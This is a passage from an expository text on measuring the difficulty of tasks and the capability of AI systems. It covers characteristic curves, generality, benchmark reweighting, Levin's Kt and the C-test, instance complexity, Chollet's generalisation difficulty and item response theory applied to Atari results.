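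Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo defined generality differently. They calculated the variance of a system's results at each level of difficulty, added up the variances and took the reciprocal. A and C both get infinite generality under this definition because their results don't vary within any level, even though C fails everything at each low level and solves everything at each high one. The 2021 definition avoids this by also requiring the successes to be on the easy side.

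### Why high generality makes a system predictable

If A's capability is 5 and its normalised generality is 1, a tester can predict its result on any instance whose difficulty is known. The tester also needs few trials to find A's limit. A success at difficulty 4.9 and a failure at 5.1 are enough to predict the result on every instance outside that range, because a perfectly general system that solves one instance also solves every easier one. For B, a tester who knows its capability and an instance's difficulty can predict only a 50% chance of success.

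Comparing systems also becomes simpler. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo give the example of one agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another perfect up to difficulty 2. If both fail every problem beyond their limits, the first solves everything the second solves. Changing the mix of problems then can't put the second agent ahead, so the ranking reversals described earlier can't happen.

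A higher curve isn't enough for this. A system that solves 60% of the instances at every level can fail some that are solved by a system with only 50% at every level. A test made up of those instances would reverse the ranking. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point when he requires the better system to solve every instance up to the highest level at which the other solves anything.

A system with low generality can still be predictable in other ways. Someone who has seen C's curve can predict its results as easily as A's. The calculator that multiplies only even numbers is predictable for anyone who looks at the last digits. B's curve could belong to a system that always solves the same half of the instances, or to one that has a 50% chance on each. A threshold of 70% would separate these two, since the first would still solve half of the instances and the second none. When generality is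 high, the tester can predict results from difficulty and capability alone, without having to discover such patterns.

### Calculating the score on a new mix of problems

Characteristic curves don't make expected performance obsolete. A shopkeeper still wants to know how often the till will be wrong, and the curve can help her find out. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, splits the probability of an instance into the probability of its difficulty level and its probability among instances of that level:

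$$p(\mu)=p(h)\,p(\mu\mid h)$$

Averaging success within each level first gives $\psi(h)$. Averaging these results over the levels then gives the expected performance:

$$\Psi(\pi,p)=\int_0^\infty p(h)\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

If 80% of the instances have a difficulty below 5, A scores 80% and C scores 20%. If 30% do, A scores 30% and C scores 70%. B scores 50% on both mixes. When difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 10, all three score 50%, which is their capability divided by the length of the range.

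A tester can therefore measure the curve once and let each user supply a different mix of difficulty levels. A shop and a maker of encryption software could use the same curve for multiplication. The curve must cover every level the users will meet, because no weighting can fill in a level that nobody tested. The instances within each level must also occur in the same proportions as in the test, since otherwise $\psi(h)$ may change.

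### Recovering an original score from a harder benchmark

Developers often make a benchmark harder by adding examples that existing systems get wrong. This lowers scores and makes it unclear how well a new system would do on the original problems. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) tested whether characteristic curves could be used to estimate this.

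They used three collections of images, including CIFAR10, which has 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They defined each image's difficulty as the average error that a set of other models made on it, rescaled from 0 to 10. A random quarter of each collection served as the original benchmark. In their simplest design, half of the harder benchmark came from the original one and half consisted of the hardest images in the remaining three quarters. They trained two kinds of neural network on the harder benchmark, measured success in five bands of difficulty, and weighted each result by that band's share of the original benchmark.

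One network scored 69.05% on the harder version of CIFAR10. Reweighting its curve gave an estimate of 76.42% for the original benchmark, where the network scored 76.69%. Across all three collections and both kinds of network, the estimates for this design were within 0.8 percentage points of the measured scores. The unadjusted scores were 1 to 18 points too low.

The method also helps to explain the drop in the score. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of network on the original CIFAR10 benchmark, it scored 77.11%, about 8 points above the 69.05%. The network trained on harder images scored only about 0.4 points lower on the original test, which is less than the usual variation between repetitions. The other 7.6 points came from the harder mix of test images.

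The estimates were less accurate when the hard images had to include equal numbers from each class. For one network on pictures of clothing, the estimate was 78.75% and the measured score was 74.97%. Rebalancing the classes changed which images made up each level of difficulty. For example, if most of the hard pictures in a collection show shirts, replacing many of them with equally hard pictures of shoes can change a network's score at that level.

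This is early evidence that the reweighting works in practice, though the conditions were favourable. The hard images came from the same collections as the originals, and the simplest design chose them purely by difficulty. Developers who collect one system's mistakes, or write new problems to trick it, usually also change the mix of problems within each difficulty level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues warn that nobody can recover the original score without knowing how that mix changed.

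### Choosing among instances of equal difficulty

Even among instances of equal difficulty, the result can depend on which ones the tester chooses. Suppose the difficulty of a multiplication is the number of digits in the longer number, and a system can multiply a long number by a single digit but fails when both numbers have more than one digit. At difficulty 20, the system always succeeds if the tester uses only single-digit multipliers, but almost never succeeds if the tester gives equal weight to every pair, because both numbers have 20 digits in about 82% of the pairs and hardly any pair has a single-digit multiplier.

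Counting single-digit products instead of digits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Multiplying a 5-digit number by a 4-digit number takes 20 single-digit products, as many as multiplying a 20-digit number by a single digit, but the system in the example can do only the second. The weights at a level matter unless the system does equally well on every instance there. Testers can check how much by recalculating the curve with different weights.

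Equal weights aren't always possible. Hernández-Orallo considers a difficulty function based on the length of a task's simplest adequate solution. A solution as short as "always press the left button" works for infinitely many tasks, so those tasks can't all have the same positive weight. He proposes giving more weight to tasks with short descriptions, as Legg and Hutter do, but only among tasks of equal difficulty. The choice of programming language then affects the weights again, but it can no longer make easy tasks outweigh hard ones.

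Hernández-Orallo also considers giving equal weight to every solution of a given length and then choosing tasks that each solution can handle. He favoured this approach in 2018 because it ensures a variety of solutions at each level. Otherwise, a test could consist of hundreds of different tasks that all have the same solution. The approach still needs weights for the tasks that share a solution.

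Testers could avoid weights by requiring success on every instance at a level, but then a single error would mean failure. A system that gets one in a billion 20-digit products wrong would fail at level 20, just like a system that gets them all wrong. People sometimes misread even single-digit numbers, so almost nobody would pass at level 1.

Requiring the system to succeed on each instance at least 70% of the time allows for random slips, so a person who occasionally misreads a digit can still pass. This threshold doesn't help with a system that always gets one particular pair wrong, and testers are unlikely to find that pair. A system that fails on 0.3% of instances has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 1,000 randomly chosen instances, so a perfect score leaves that failure rate plausible. The 0.3% is also an average over the distribution from which the tester drew the instances.

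So the tester still has to weight the instances within each level, unless a single counterexample can refute the claim. These weights leave much less room for choice than a distribution over all instances does. If a system solves between 90% and 100% of the instances at some level under any reasonable weighting, the tester can report that range and let readers judge whether it is narrow enough.

### How the scale changes capability

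Capability also depends on the distances between levels of difficulty. Suppose a tester replaces every difficulty with its square, so that 5 becomes 25 and 10 becomes 100. The instances stay in the same order, but A now solves everything from 0 to 25, B solves half of everything from 0 to 100, and C solves everything from 25 to 100. Their capabilities, which were all 5, are now 25, 50 and 75. With square roots instead of squares, they would be about 2.2, 1.6 and 0.9, and A would come first.

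The three systems keep their normalised generality of 1, 0 and −1 on every scale because they are extreme or perfectly even cases. For most systems, the value depends on the scale. For example, if a system's success rate falls linearly from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10, its normalised generality is 0.67 on the original scale and 0.60 on the squared one.

Squaring has the same effect on capability as changing the weights of the levels. In terms of the original difficulties, the area on the squared scale is

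$$\int_0^{10}\psi(h)\,2h\,dh$$

so success at level 8 counts twice as much as success at level 4. The C-test made this kind of choice explicit. Its scoring formula, which Hernández-Orallo reproduces, multiplies the result at each level by $h^e$. Setting $e=0$ treats all levels alike, and setting $e=1$ gives them the same relative weights as squaring the difficulties. A tester who says nothing about weights and simply reports an area has still chosen a set of weights by choosing a scale.

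Some comparisons don't depend on the difficulty scale. If one system's curve is never below another's, its capability is at least as high on every scale that preserves the order of difficulty. If A solves everything up to a particular instance and nothing harder, that also stays true on every such scale. Expected performance on a given mix of instances stays the same too, because rescaling changes the mix along with the curve. But if two curves cross, a tester can put either system ahead by stretching the part of the range where that system does better, and "twice as capable" has no meaning until someone has fixed the distances between difficulty levels.

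Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend looking at a curve's trend because both the scale and the way results are grouped into bands can affect its area. Bands can also change the spread. Suppose a tester sorts A's results into bands four units wide, with instances spaced evenly. The band from 4 to 8 then shows 25% success, because A solves only those between 4 and 5. A's capability is still 5, but its spread rises from 0 to about 1.7, so A no longer looks perfectly general.

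Measuring capability, rather than just ranking systems, requires a meaningful unit of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo prefers units that can sensibly be added together. Multiplication has at least two candidate units, the digit and the single-digit product. Suppose one system can multiply numbers of up to 40 digits and another stops at 20. The first gets twice as far measured in digits but four times as far measured in single-digit products, because the hardest problems it solves take 1,600 products and the other system's take 400.

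## Difficulty computed from the resources a solution needs

Counting digits and counting single-digit products both measure a multiplication's difficulty by the lengths of its two numbers. For many other tasks, length is a poor guide to difficulty. In a satisfiability problem, for example, the task is to determine whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets every constraint on them. In the most studied random version, each constraint applies to three variables and rules out one of the eight combinations of their values. With 500 variables, there are about $10^{150}$ possible choices of values.

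In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque ran a standard search program on random problems of this kind. Problems with few constraints per variable were easy, because most choices the program made could still lead to a solution. Problems with many constraints per variable were also fairly easy, because the program ran into contradictions after fixing only a few values. The hardest problems had about 4.3 constraints per variable, the ratio at which about half of the problems have a solution. So a random problem with 500 variables and 5,000 constraints usually takes much less work than one with the same number of variables and 2,150 constraints, although it is more than twice as long.

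The ratio of constraints to variables doesn't measure the difficulty of a single problem either, because it only predicts the work needed for a typical random problem. If all 2,150 constraints hold whenever the first variable is true, a single guess solves the problem.

A tester could instead count the steps that a standard method takes, but the count depends on the method. Hernández-Orallo compares the divisions 1252/626 and 13528/13528. A general division procedure may take more steps on the second, yet most people see at once that the answer is 1, because they know a shortcut for equal numbers. A program can have any number of such shortcuts, and each one changes which divisions count as easy. Looking regular doesn't make the second division easy either, since $13528^{13528}$ looks just as regular but its value has nearly 56,000 digits.

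### Levin's Kt and the cost of searching for a solution

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that doesn't depend on choosing one method. It considers every program $p$ that outputs a given string $x$ on a reference machine $U$:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p:\,U(p)=x}\big(L(p)+\log_2 S(p)\big)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $S(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. Dropping the second term gives Kolmogorov complexity, which treats two programs of equal length the same even if one finishes at once and the other runs for a million years. If the first term were dropped instead, the best program would usually be one that stores $x$ in full and prints it.

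Adding a program's length to the logarithm of its running time gives a measure of how long it would take to find the program. Levin's universal search, which he described in 1973, looks for it in phases, without any prior knowledge. In phase $i$, it runs every program of up to $i$ bits and allows a program of length $L$ to take $2^{i-L}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each new phase doubles these limits and admits programs that are one bit longer. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps first gets enough of them in phase 20, and so does a 15-bit program that needs 32.

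If no program is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-L}$ for all programs add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps, and all the phases up to phase $k$ together take fewer than $2^{k+1}$. For either of the two programs above, $k$ is 20, so the search takes at most about two million steps. The first successful program is one with the smallest sum of length and log time, so $Kt$ is roughly the logarithm of the longest time the search could take, and each extra unit of $Kt$ doubles that time. Hernández-Orallo notes that the real time may be much shorter, since many programs stop before they reach their limits.

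Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is also computable. Once a tester knows one program for which the sum is 20, the tester can stop any program that has run for more than $2^{20}$ steps, because its sum would exceed 20 even if it eventually printed $x$.

A difficulty measure can be computable and still take a great deal of computation. Shane Legg and Joel Veness, whom Hernández-Orallo quotes in his 2014 note, estimate that grading a test item with a 15-symbol program takes more than two trillion program runs. At a million runs per second, that would take over three weeks. Hernández-Orallo replies that a tester has to do this only once, before the test, and that designers of human tests also spend most of their effort on choosing good questions. This reply is fair for short programs but fails for longer ones, because every extra symbol multiplies the number of programs to try.

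Another way to reduce the computation is to use a very small language. In his 2019 experiments, Hernández-Orallo used simple agents in worlds made of rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. He could check every agent program up to a certain size and use program size as the measure of difficulty. The results are exact, but the tasks have no use outside the experiment.

### Working out the difficulty of a letter series

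Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, who introduced the C-test in 1998, used $Kt$ to grade its letter series. Hernández-Orallo gives these examples:

| $Kt$ | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The series with difficulty 12 alternates between two simpler series. The letters in odd positions are a, z, y, x, which go backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. Those in even positions are a, c, e, which go forwards two letters at a time, so the next letter is g.

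A made-up language shows how a calculation of this kind works. Suppose the machine remembers two letters, both "a" at the start, and works on one at a time. Its instructions are "print", "next letter", "previous letter", "switch to the other letter" and "repeat from the start". If the language has room for eight instructions, each takes 3 bits.

For a, d, g, j, the program is "print, next, next, next, repeat". It is 15 bits long and prints the fourth letter on its 16th step, so its total is 15 + log₂ 16 = 19. The other series needs "print, previous, switch, print, next, next, switch, repeat". This program is 24 bits long and prints the seventh letter on its 25th step, so its total is about 28.6. The second series is harder in this language too, but the gap is almost 10 units, compared with 3 in the C-test. A capability measured as the area under a curve would therefore change with the language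 even if the order of the items didn't.

The order of difficulty can also change. Three of the eight codes are still free, and a designer could assign one to a new instruction, "weave", that does the work of the first seven instructions in the longer program. The program "weave, repeat" would then produce the second series with 6 bits and 7 steps, for a total of about 9. The series a, d, g, j would still total 19, so it would become the harder one.

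As in Legg and Hutter's measure, changing the machine can change the length of the shortest program only by a limited amount, which matters little when programs are long. But the three C-test examples above differ by only 5 units, and the extra instruction shortened one program by 18 bits. People's success rates fell as $Kt$ rose, which supports the C-test's choice of language. The definition alone does not imply this result.

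Letter series also need a single defensible answer, because a complicated enough rule can justify any next letter. The test's designers called this requirement unquestionability, and took account of rival programs of similar complexity to meet it. If two equally simple programs continue a series differently, a "wrong" letter doesn't show that someone failed to find a pattern.

### Whether gabcdef is easier to sort than gdaefcb

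$Kt$ is defined for a single string, but most tasks require a method that works on many instances. In his 2015 paper, Hernández-Orallo asks how anyone can call "sort gabcdef" easier than "sort gdaefcb" without first choosing a sorting algorithm or a distribution of algorithms. Most people would expect gabcdef to be easier because only the g is out of place.

Insertion sort supports that view. It takes the letters one at a time and moves each one back past any larger letters. This requires 6 moves for gabcdef and 14 for gdaefcb. Selection sort repeatedly scans the remaining letters for the smallest and makes 21 comparisons for either list.

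If a task consists of a single list, finding the shortest program that solves it isn't enough to determine its difficulty, because a program can store the answer. Both lists have the same letters, so "print abcdefg" solves either.

This is why Hernández-Orallo ties the difficulty of an instance to its task. To define it, he considers programs that would be worth having for the whole task. The cost of a program is its length plus the logarithm of its expected running time. For every possible pass mark on the task, from 0% to 100%, he takes the cheapest program that reaches the mark. The difficulty of an instance is then the cost of the cheapest program in this collection that solves it:

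$$h(\mu\mid M)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\mathrm{Opt}(M),\ \pi\text{ solves }\mu}\big(L(\pi)+\log_2 S(\pi,M)\big)$$

Let $M$ be the task, $S(\pi,M)$ the expected number of steps program $\pi$ takes on it, and $\mathrm{Opt}(M)$ the set of programs that need the fewest resources. If the task includes lists of other letters, "Print abcdefg" drops out of $\mathrm{Opt}(M)$, because it solves too few of them to be the program that reaches any useful score with the fewest resources.

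Suppose only three programs are in the running, with invented costs, and two testers use different mixes of lists:

| Program | Cost | Share solved, first mix | Share solved, second mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the list | 11 | 1% | 10% |
| Move the first letter to its place | 12 | 10% | 1% |
| Sort any list | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In the first mix, the program that moves the first letter needs the fewest resources to reach a pass mark of 5%, so it belongs to the collection. It sorts gabcdef, which therefore has a difficulty of 12. The string gdaefcb needs the full sorting program and has a difficulty of 20, which agrees with the intuition that it is harder to sort.

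In the second mix, reversing the list needs fewer resources and solves more instances than moving the first letter, so moving the first letter is never the way to reach any mark with the fewest resources. Only the full sorting program is left for gabcdef, and the list's difficulty rises to 20 even though only the frequency of lists like it has changed. The definition therefore fails the test for independence from the distribution, $h_p(\mu)=h_q(\mu)$. Hernández-Orallo describes this kind of difficulty as "rareness", and in his framework the mix of instances is part of the task. Anyone who wants to use the definition to separate rare problems from hard ones must fix the mix in advance.

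He also suggests a variant that counts the program's steps on the instance instead of its average over the task. This can assign different difficulties to two lists that need the same program, but the result again depends on which algorithm is chosen. Two division programs might be equally short and equally fast on average, although one solves 7674/2558 quickly and the other slowly. A slight change to the reference machine could then decide which program needs the fewest resources overall, and so whether 7674/2558 is easy. He doesn't claim that any of these versions gives an intuitive value for every task and instance.

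### Allowing a program to pass but never to err

Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe found a way to rule out lucky answers without using frequencies. In *Instance Complexity* (1994), they let a program decline to answer, but don't let it give a wrong answer to any instance of the task. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the instance complexity of $x$ is

$$ic^t(x:A)=\min\{L(p): p(x)=A(x),\ \text{and } p(y)\in\{A(y),\text{pass}\}\text{ for every }y\}$$

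where $A(y)$ is the correct answer to instance $y$ and $p$ must finish within the time limit $t$ on every input. "Always answer yes" doesn't qualify unless yes is always correct.

The same idea works for sorting and division. One sorting program that qualifies moves the first item to the end, returns the result if it is in order, and otherwise passes. This program solves gabcdef. A program that always prints abcdefg doesn't qualify, because it gives the wrong answer for a list of other letters. For division, a qualifying program can answer 1 if the two numbers are equal and not zero, and otherwise pass. This makes 13528/13528 easy even if a general division program lacks the shortcut.

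Instance complexity depends on which instances the task contains, but not on how often they occur. A rare list counts as much as a common one, because a single error on either disqualifies a program. So this measure is independent of the distribution in the sense defined at the start, as long as the set of instances, the time limit and the programming language stay the same.

A program can still store an answer, but it now has to store enough of the instance to recognise that instance. For a list of seven letters, this takes about 33 bits, plus a little for the answer. A general sorting program may well be longer than that, and perhaps even the program that moves one item is too, so the measure might not separate gabcdef from gdaefcb. For a shuffled list of 1,000 items, storing the instance takes over 8,500 bits, and a general sorting program is much shorter. Orponen and his colleagues conjectured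 that every problem without a fast general method has infinitely many instances for which no program is much shorter than one that stores the instance.

Instance complexity is a limited measure of difficulty for tasks with fast general methods, such as sorting and multiplication. If the time limit grows fast enough with input length, one fixed sorting program handles every list, so no list can have an instance complexity above that program's length, even if it has a billion items. Likewise, the length of the usual multiplication program sets the same upper limit for two 40-digit numbers as for shorter ones. Instance complexity measures how long a program an instance requires, but a tester who wants to know at what input length a system fails also has to measure the amount of computation.

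It is also impossible to compute in general. One run is enough to check that a program solves $x$, but checking that it never errs on infinitely many other inputs requires a proof. No procedure can find or rule out such a proof for every program. In practice, a tester could only check a sample of inputs, which would mean choosing a distribution.

### The complexity of the solution and the complexity of the environment

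In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the solution, but in most tasks the problem and the solution are different. A maze with thousands of randomly placed walls takes a long program to describe, but if all the walls are connected to the outer wall, the rule "keep your right hand on the wall" is enough to find the exit.

In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed to grade a task by the length of the shortest acceptable policy, which is a program for acting in it:

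$$h_\epsilon(\mu)=\min\{L(\pi):\psi(\pi,\mu)\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, a policy is acceptable if its average score is at least 0.9. The maze is easy on this scale, but Legg and Hutter's measure gives it the same tiny weight as any other task with an equally long description, including tasks that take great skill. Hernández-Orallo first sorts tasks by the complexity of their solutions, then decides how much weight to give each level. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does has the lowest difficulty, and one that never gives any reward has infinite difficulty.

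The proposal also ensures that an agent's capability is finite. If an agent's program is 80 bits long and performs acceptably on a task, the shortest acceptable policy for that task is at most 80 bits long. The agent therefore fails every task above difficulty 80, and the area under its characteristic curve can't exceed 80 even if every level has the same weight.

Difficulty here depends only on the shortest acceptable policy, although a task with many short solutions should be easier than a task with one. Hernández-Orallo considers a formula that includes all acceptable policies. With this formula, a task with a single acceptable policy of 10 bits still has a difficulty of 10. A second acceptable policy of that length lowers the difficulty to 9.5, and if all 1,024 strings of 10 bits were acceptable policies, the difficulty would be 5.

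Length alone, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. A chess program that contains the rules and tries every possible continuation is not much longer than the rules, but no computer could finish running it. Hernández-Orallo therefore adds the logarithm of the expected number of steps to the length, as in $Kt$. With this change, the agent with an 80-bit program may succeed at any level of difficulty, because a task with a short solution can still be very difficult if that solution is slow. A limit on running time restores the guarantee that the agent fails above some level.

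Chess also shows that this measure can trade program length against running time in strange ways. A common estimate is that there are about $10^{120}$ possible games, so trying them all would add about 400 to the difficulty. By this measure, a program that checks every game has a lower total than a longer one that plays well in seconds, unless the longer program's extra instructions take fewer than 400 bits, or 50 characters of ordinary text.

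This result makes sense for a blind search. Finding a particular set of 1,000 extra bits by trial and error would take up to $2^{1000}$ attempts, far more than $10^{120}$. Hernández-Orallo regards 200 as a more than sufficient maximum for a test because searching through programs of that length is so hard without prior knowledge. But people don't learn chess by trying random programs, and neither do neural networks. Training a network adjusts millions of numbers according to how much each change improves the result.

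His 2015 paper, Universal Psychometrics Tasks, takes some of this into account. One of its tasks is to reproduce a long, fixed text, which the agent sees after each attempt. On the first attempt, the agent would need a program that already contains the text, perhaps in compressed form. On later attempts, if it can remember earlier ones, a very short program that copies the text from memory is enough. So the difficulty depends on how many attempts the agent gets and what it can observe.

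The paper also adds the cost of checking a solution. One run is enough to check whether a program prints the right letters, but in a game of chance, a bad policy may win and a good one may lose. The number of trials that a tester needs is about

$$n=\frac{z^2\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $m$ is the margin by which the average score exceeds the pass mark, and $z$ depends on the required confidence (1.96 for 95%). Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of trials. In one of the paper's examples, a 10-bit policy that takes 200 steps and always scores 1 needs 4 trials to show that it beats a pass mark of 0.5, and the difficulty is 19.6. If it scores 0.51 instead, cautious assumptions about the variance raise the number of trials to 93 and the difficulty to 24.2.

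### Solvers whose costs differ from the machine's

All of these measures count bits and steps on an idealised computer, but different things may be hard for a dolphin or a person. Researchers have shown dolphins and sea lions two panels of dots and rewarded them for choosing the one with fewer dots, or in some studies more. For a program that counts the dots, nearly all pairs of panels are about equally easy. Hernández-Orallo also describes a program that picks random points on each panel, checks how many of them are black, and chooses the lighter panel. For this program, the hard pairs are those with similar black areas, regardless of how many dots each panel has.

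The program was right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10, about 85% with 50 and about 87% with 100. Many studies count 80% as success, so the program would pass with 50 points. If the pass mark were 100%, no number of points would be enough, because three large dots can cover a larger area than five small ones. The pass mark can therefore change how much work a task takes, which method solves it and, as a result, how the instances rank in difficulty.

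An animal's brain might do something closer to sampling than to counting. If so, a difficulty function based on the counting program that needs the fewest resources would order the pairs wrongly for that animal, even if the function were calculated perfectly. Changing the reference machine to one with instructions that compare areas using few resources would help, but it would fit the scale to a particular kind of solver.

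The effort a solution takes also depends on how the solver gets its method. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes being told a solution, where the effort depends on the solution's length, from watching someone carry it out, where it depends on the number of steps, and from searching for it. A teacher can pass on a 100-bit method in 100 bits, while a blind search may have to go through $2^{100}$ candidates. A child who learns long multiplication at school doesn't have to invent it, so for her the difficulty of 17 × 23 lies in applying the method. $Kt$ would be a good measure of that difficulty only if the search effort happened to rise and fall with the work of applying the method to each problem.

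One way to avoid relying on an idealised machine is to measure physical resources. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) proposes describing tasks by the time and energy they require, and by the share of all possible action sequences that succeed. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, so a random attempt has a one in a thousand chance of opening it, and one random attempt at each of two such locks has a one in a million chance of opening both. These probabilities don't depend on how often anyone encounters such a lock.

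A difficulty measure based on the share of action sequences that succeed depends on which actions are possible. If a solver trying to open a lock can also cut it off with bolt cutters, that share changes. Giving every sequence equal weight also amounts to assuming that the solver acts at random, and a random solver almost never gets a long multiplication right, whether or not a simple method exists. Thórisson and colleagues acknowledge that every sequence can be mapped out only for very small tasks, and hope to estimate larger tasks from their parts.

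### Difficulty relative to what a system has already learned

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a quantity called generalisation difficulty, which looks similar to the measures above because it also uses the lengths of programs. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and for that he needed to know how far a test goes beyond the system's training. The training consists of a series of problems with feedback, called a curriculum. For a task $M$ and a curriculum $C$, the definition amounts to

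$$GD(M,C)=\frac{H(\text{solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

The solution is the shortest program that reaches the required score on the test, and the training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the curriculum. $H(a)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $a$, and $H(a\mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ given $b$ as input. The result is 0 if the training solution already passes the test, and close to 1 if it is no help.

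Suppose the test consists of multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers. If every training problem multiplies a number by 1, the shortest program that solves them all copies the first number. Turning it into a multiplication program means writing nearly all the multiplication code from scratch, so the generalisation difficulty is close to 1. If the training problems are thousands of varied multiplications, the shortest program that solves them all is probably a general multiplication program, and the generalisation difficulty is close to 0. The test problems are the same in both cases and take the same number of single-digit multiplications.

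Chollet's generalisation difficulty is a proportion, so it doesn't show how complex a solution is. A task with a million-bit solution scores 0 if the training covers all of it, while a task with a 20-bit solution unrelated to the training scores close to 1. The measure is useful for separating learning from practice, but its ranking of multiplication problems can change when the training does.

A second version also adds the system's initial state, before training, to the input of $H(a\mid b)$. The task then has a difficulty close to 0 for a program that already contains a multiplication routine, but not for other programs. This suits Chollet's purpose, since a system shouldn't get credit for skills that its developers built in. But it would make characteristic curves hard to compare, because each system would have its own difficulty scale.

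Both versions rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a computable distance between solutions. The paper represents each task's solution as a diagram of connected components, such as "open a browser tab" or "save to a file", and compares the structure of two diagrams without running either. A task's generalisation difficulty then depends on how far its solution is from the nearest solutions in the training set. Adding a near-copy of the solution to that set lowers the task's difficulty, even though the solution uses as many components as before.

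## Difficulty estimated from who solves an instance and how long it takes

Teachers usually judge how hard an exam question is by trying it on some pupils and counting how many get it right. This measure of difficulty is extrinsic, because it depends on how a group of people or systems performed. Measures that use program length and running time, which teachers rarely work out, are intrinsic, because they need only the problem and a machine to run solutions on.

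A raw success rate depends on who took the test. If 30% of ten-year-olds and 95% of accountants can solve a problem about percentages, it looks hard in a primary school and easy in an accountancy firm. Psychologists account for this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the solvers together.

### How item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together

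IRT gives each question, or item, a difficulty $b$ and each solver an ability $\theta$ on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, a solver has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, $a$, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. If $a=1$, a solver one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance and a solver one unit below it has a 27% chance. If $a=2$, the chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two solvers more sharply. Some versions add a parameter for guessing, so the chance on a four-option question never falls below 25%.

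The same formula turns success rates back into positions on the scale, because the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equals $a(\theta-b)$. Suppose two AI models try two problems 100 times each, with these results:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80% | 50% |
| Weak model | 50% | 20% |

At the start, the tester knows neither the abilities nor the difficulties. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe the usual method, which is to guess the abilities, find the difficulties that best fit that guess, use those difficulties to refine the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates converge.

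With $a=1$ and both abilities starting at 0, the average success rate of 65% on problem 1 gives it a difficulty of −0.62, and problem 2 gets 0.62. With those difficulties, the strong model's 130 successes in 200 attempts fit an ability of 0.68, and the weak model gets −0.68. Another round moves all four numbers to 0.69 or −0.69, and they stay there. The strong model is then 1.39 units above problem 1, for which the formula gives the 80% in the table.

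The predictions depend only on the difference between a solver's ability and an instance's difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so the tester has to choose a zero, usually the average solver's ability.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied item response theory (IRT) to 49 Atari video games and about 40 AI techniques, counting a game as solved if the technique reached the human score. They had to leave out eight games, seven because no technique reached the human score and one because every technique did. If nobody solves an item, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results equally well. IRT therefore can't be used to estimate how hard an unsolved problem is, whereas we can count the digits in a multiplication even if no one has solved it.

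Their results also show why difficulty is hard to interpret without discrimination. Tennis had the highest difficulty, 8.22, but its discrimination was −0.13, so weaker techniques did slightly better than stronger ones. A program can avoid losing many points in Tennis by never serving. Putting the two numbers into the formula gives a technique of average ability about a 74% chance of reaching the human score, so most techniques pass the game rated hardest. When discrimination is negative, $b$ is still the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, but solvers below that ability are more likely to succeed than to fail.

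### What happens when the items or the solvers change

If the tester runs problem 1 a thousand times and problem 2 a hundred times, the strong model still solves the first in about 80% of runs and the second in about 50%, so their difficulties don't change. As long as the group of solvers stays the same, a problem's difficulty doesn't depend on how often anyone uses it, and the condition $h_p(\mu)=h_q(\mu)$ holds.

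It holds exactly only if the formula fits the data. When it doesn't, the most heavily used items most influence the estimated abilities, which affect the estimated difficulties of all the other items.

Changing the solvers can distort the difficulty estimates much more. Suppose ten ordinary AI models each read a clock face correctly 80% of the time and multiply two long numbers correctly 20% of the time. A tester then adds copies of an odd model that reads the clock correctly 2% of the time and multiplies the numbers correctly 98% of the time. The odd model has the same average score as the others, so IRT with equal discriminations gives every model an ability of 0.

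| Copies of the odd model | Group's success on clock | Group's success on product | Difficulty of clock | Difficulty of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 21.5% | 78.5% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Ten copies are enough to reverse the order of difficulty, even though the clock and the product are unchanged and occur as often as before.

Near-copies are common in collections of AI results because developers release many versions of one system. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo found many near-copies of DQN, a learning method that many of their sources had tested or modified. They removed any set of results that correlated above 0.99 with another, but kept results for the same technique with different settings. A threshold like this catches exact duplicates, but a model that differs slightly from its predecessor still counts as a separate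 solver.

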